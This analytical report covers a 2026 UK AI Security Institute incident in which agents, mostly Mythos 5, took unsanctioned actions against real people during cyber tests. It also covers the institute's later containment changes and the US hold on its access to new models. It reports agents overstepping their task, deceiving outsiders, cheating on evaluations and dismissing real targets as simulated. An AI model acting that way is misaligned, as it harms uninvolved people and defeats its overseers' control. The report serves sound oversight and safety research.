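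### The July incident

The incident happened while the institute was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, in 122 runs across seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs went beyond their task and took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, including attempts to deceive people who had nothing to do with the test. The most serious attempts failed. A few actions had a limited effect outside the test, but the investigation found no resulting harm.

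The institute had given the agents internet access because it wanted to measure what a capable human attacker could do, and such an attacker can go online and download tools. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Both choices were common in frontier evaluations. The agents never broke out of the sandbox that separated them from the institute's other systems.

A mistake in the set-up made the misbehaviour worse, because in some runs the prompt led the agent to believe wrongly that it could not solve the task within the rules. This can't fully explain the misbehaviour, since an agent sometimes misbehaved even when it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended.

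Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The actions occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%), one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3%) and none of the 44 runs by the other five models. These rates are rough because the runs were not independent. A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, and agents in some later runs used what it had left behind.

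On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers. Within about an hour, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. They also cut off their colleagues' access to the most capable models. The institute made the incident public on 4 August, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026).

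### The pause and the security changes

The institute then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes before it would resume them. The first was to adopt the tighter control of internet access that it already had in all its other evaluations. Staff now have to justify giving agents access, which they had allowed by default in these tests. The second was to monitor each evaluation as it runs, with the ability to block actions that fall outside the task. In July the institute had only general security monitoring, which detected the suspicious traffic afterwards. The third was to design each evaluation on the assumption that a capable model may act outside its task, and to check that the model can solve the task in the intended way.

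On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that several of the institute's teams had made these changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, and that the institute could now resume "most evaluation activity". AISI called the work a first phase, so some tests presumably stayed on hold.

The pause lasted about nine weeks and covered only part of the institute's work. On 28 September, with the pause nearly over, UK AISI published a study of how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra behaved in simulations that could not harm real people. The model took unsanctioned offensive action more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The institute could therefore still study the kind of behaviour that had caused the incident, although a model might act differently if it knew that the people were real.

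### Failure of containment or success in detection

There is a strong case that this was a failure of containment. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. It had reason to do so, because on 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action, it had published its finding that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The one-hour response also looks less impressive given that the behaviour began on 25 July and about three days passed before anyone at AISI noticed. People outside AISI stopped the most serious attempt. In several cases the margin was narrow and depended on someone being vigilant.

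The institute admitted that it "did not anticipate" activity of this extent and severity, according to *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026). Testing capacity includes the ability to test safely, which Britain lacked for those three days while it ran its hardest cyber tests.

The more favourable reading is based on how the institute handled the incident. Its own monitoring raised the alert, and its staff then searched the transcripts of all 122 runs for other instances of the behaviour and informed the people and organisations affected. The public account includes the institute's own errors, including the faulty prompts, and a plan for an independent review by METR, the non-profit evaluator, though the two had not yet agreed on its scope.

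The institute also investigated why the main model had behaved as it did. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 23 October 2026) described experiments in simulated copies of the original evaluation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results. The researchers advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour just because a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Few other governments could have done this useful work, which required continued use of the model.

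Both readings are partly right, since the institute's containment was poor in July but its investigation afterwards was good. Its record looks slightly better when compared with others, because several organisations' agents took unintended actions during evaluations in 2026, and the developers that had similar incidents have far more money. The new safeguards are harder to judge from outside. A configuration mistake on the Zero Energy range again got past the institute's checks. It did more to spoil a measurement than to endanger anyone, but the institute's July promises had included better checks on how tasks are set up.

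### The hold on new models

British access had looked secure before the summer. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that on 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of a handful of organisations to receive both Mythos and Fable before release.

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving the institute access first. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations, and that similar American organisations got access. Only approved partners could use the model after the launch, so the institute could not buy access as a customer.

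Anthropic did not explain the decision. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) notes that the company had not linked it to the July incident, which had embarrassed Anthropic five weeks earlier. The launch announcement suggests another cause. In it, Anthropic restricted the model to American organisations and said it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to extend access to other partners, including foreign ones.

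On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

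A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the developers shared the models with partners. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story, links the request to White House concern about the cyber risks of increasingly capable models. If a model can find weaknesses in government networks, the government has reason to fix them before anyone else has the model. That reason is weaker when the model is being kept from a close ally whose cyber agency works with the American ones on this problem.

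The official added that the developers were American and that the policy had been for the US to review every new frontier model first. This is consistent with Britain's early access to Mythos and Fable only if American agencies had tested those models even earlier, or if the policy was newer than the official implied.

Britain's public response was mild. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it did not have Anthropic's model. In the House of Commons, the Liberal Democrat leader Ed Davey asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the withheld model, and Burnham acknowledged that AI posed "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The institute depends on voluntary access to models, so it has little to gain from quarrelling publicly with the companies that provide them or with the government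 that regulates those companies.

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. According to the Reuters account in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), American developers could again give Britain early access "without running afoul of" the administration. Neither the administration nor the two developers had commented by then.

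### What the reversal says about British access

Access returned after 17 days, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) conclude in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute, which relies on developers' goodwill, can no longer take privileged access for granted.

OpenAI and Anthropic could be willing to work with the institute and still hold a model back because the US government asked them to, so goodwill may not be the main weakness. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relays a CNBC report that the administration was already choosing which organisations could use the two companies' most restricted models, although the White House described participation as voluntary. The June export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had shown what could follow if a company and the administration disagreed. A British law requiring developers to submit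 their models would help with an unwilling company, but it would have done little to secure access to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to organisations in the United States.

The opposite reading is that the hold ended quickly because the institute is valuable. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, calls the reversal "a big win for the UK". This reading has some merit, since Cavanaugh and Camilleri themselves credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests. A developer that loses those tests loses free expert work on its product, and would have reason to press the White House to lift the hold. The American government also benefits somewhat when an ally finds a flaw in a model that American agencies use.

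But nobody has published the reason for the reversal, and two other explanations fit the dates equally well. American agencies may have finished testing the September models, in which case the hold worked as the White House had announced and could return with the next important release. Or the change may have been part of a wider shift in policy. On 9 October, two days before the *Telegraph* story, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents, and Reuters presented the reversal as a sign of a softer stance on international safety work. In either case, the quality of British testing would have had little to do with the reversal.

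Whichever explanation for Washington's reversal is right, Britain regained its access because another government allowed it, which supports the case that this access is fragile. The institute's value may well give Washington more to lose by cutting it off, but that didn't prevent the hold in September.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri recommend that the institute do more work that does not depend on early access. For example, it could help set standards for British companies that test AI, and it could build on Inspect, its free testing software, which other national institutes and American evaluators already use. They also warn against overstretching the technical staff. These are sensible ways to make the institute more robust, but none would let it find out what an unreleased model can do.

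### Both interruptions on one timeline

The table dates the hold from the launch of Mythos 5.1, the first model that Anthropic is known to have withheld.

| Dates in 2026 | New models from Anthropic and OpenAI | Riskiest cyber tests | What Britain lacked | Developers with agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 27 July | Available before release | Running | Adequate containment, at least from 25 July | 3 |
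| 28 July to 31 August | No known restriction | Paused | A safe way to run the tests | 3 |
| 1 to 30 September | Mythos 5.1 withheld; wider request reported on 24 September | Paused | Both | 3 |
| 1 to 10 October | Request still in force | Most testing resumed | Access | 3 |
| From 11 October | Sharing allowed again | Most testing resumed | Any tests still on hold | 3 |

Britain was short of one or the other for about 75 days, and of both for about 30. Dating the hold from Politico's report reduces the overlap to only a week. The 17-day figure has the same problem, because it measures the time between two newspaper stories. The reported reversal came 40 days after the launch of Mythos 5.1, and the real gap was probably longer, since the institute would normally have had the model for some time before the launch.

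The institute lost only part of its access and part of its testing. The reports of the request name only OpenAI and Anthropic, so Google DeepMind's models may have been unaffected, and the institute could still test open-weight models and older closed ones. The pause covered cyber evaluations but, as far as the institute disclosed, not biology or alignment evaluations. In September the two problems overlapped, which hid part of the effect of each. If the institute had had access to Mythos 5.1, it still could not have run its riskiest cyber tests on the model, but it could have tested the model's safeguards and its knowledge of biology.

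The count of agreements stayed at three in every row, though arguably no yearly indicator would record an interruption of a few weeks. For pre-release testing, the length of an interruption matters less than what developers release during it. Anthropic and OpenAI released at least four models between 1 and 22 September. Anthropic reportedly withheld both of its models from pre-release testing, which cannot be done later.

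A list of releases showing which ones the institute tested beforehand would have been a better measure, because it would have had a gap at Mythos 5.1. The weaker version used earlier, which counts developers instead of models, would not have shown this gap, because all three developers had given Britain early access at some point.

Even the frequency of posts on UK AISI's blog responded more to the interruption than the count did. The institute published at least six posts between 7 and 23 July, two between 24 July and 27 September, and six between 1 and 26 October. Of the two posts in the quiet period, one was the incident report and the other introduced a software tool. August holidays and the transfer of staff to security work probably explain some of the drop, and posts often appear long after the research they describe. Post frequency is also a crude measure, and an institute could easily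 inflate it.

### Releases since mid-October

The best evidence that access really returned is the Zero Energy test of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute received the model on 10 November, before its release and a month after the reported reversal. The test also shows that the institute was again willing to run demanding cyber evaluations on a model at least as capable as the models involved in July.

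Anthropic would be the more informative case, because it is the company known to have withheld a model. But the Zero Energy results cover only three OpenAI models, and AISI writes only that it expects to test frontier models from other developers in the future. The return of British access is therefore confirmed for OpenAI but only presumed for Anthropic, until AISI or Anthropic confirms that the institute tested a newer Claude model before its release.

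CAISI's role in these releases is harder to establish because its only two published reports on unreleased American models date from 2024. If the White House followed its policy of reviewing every new frontier model before release, some American agency had access to GPT-6.2 Astra before 10 November. That agency could equally have been CAISI or the NSA.

Britain's institute had the model for only four days, possibly because an American review came first. But the short window may just be how developers schedule their launches, since the institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, long before the White House asked anyone to wait.
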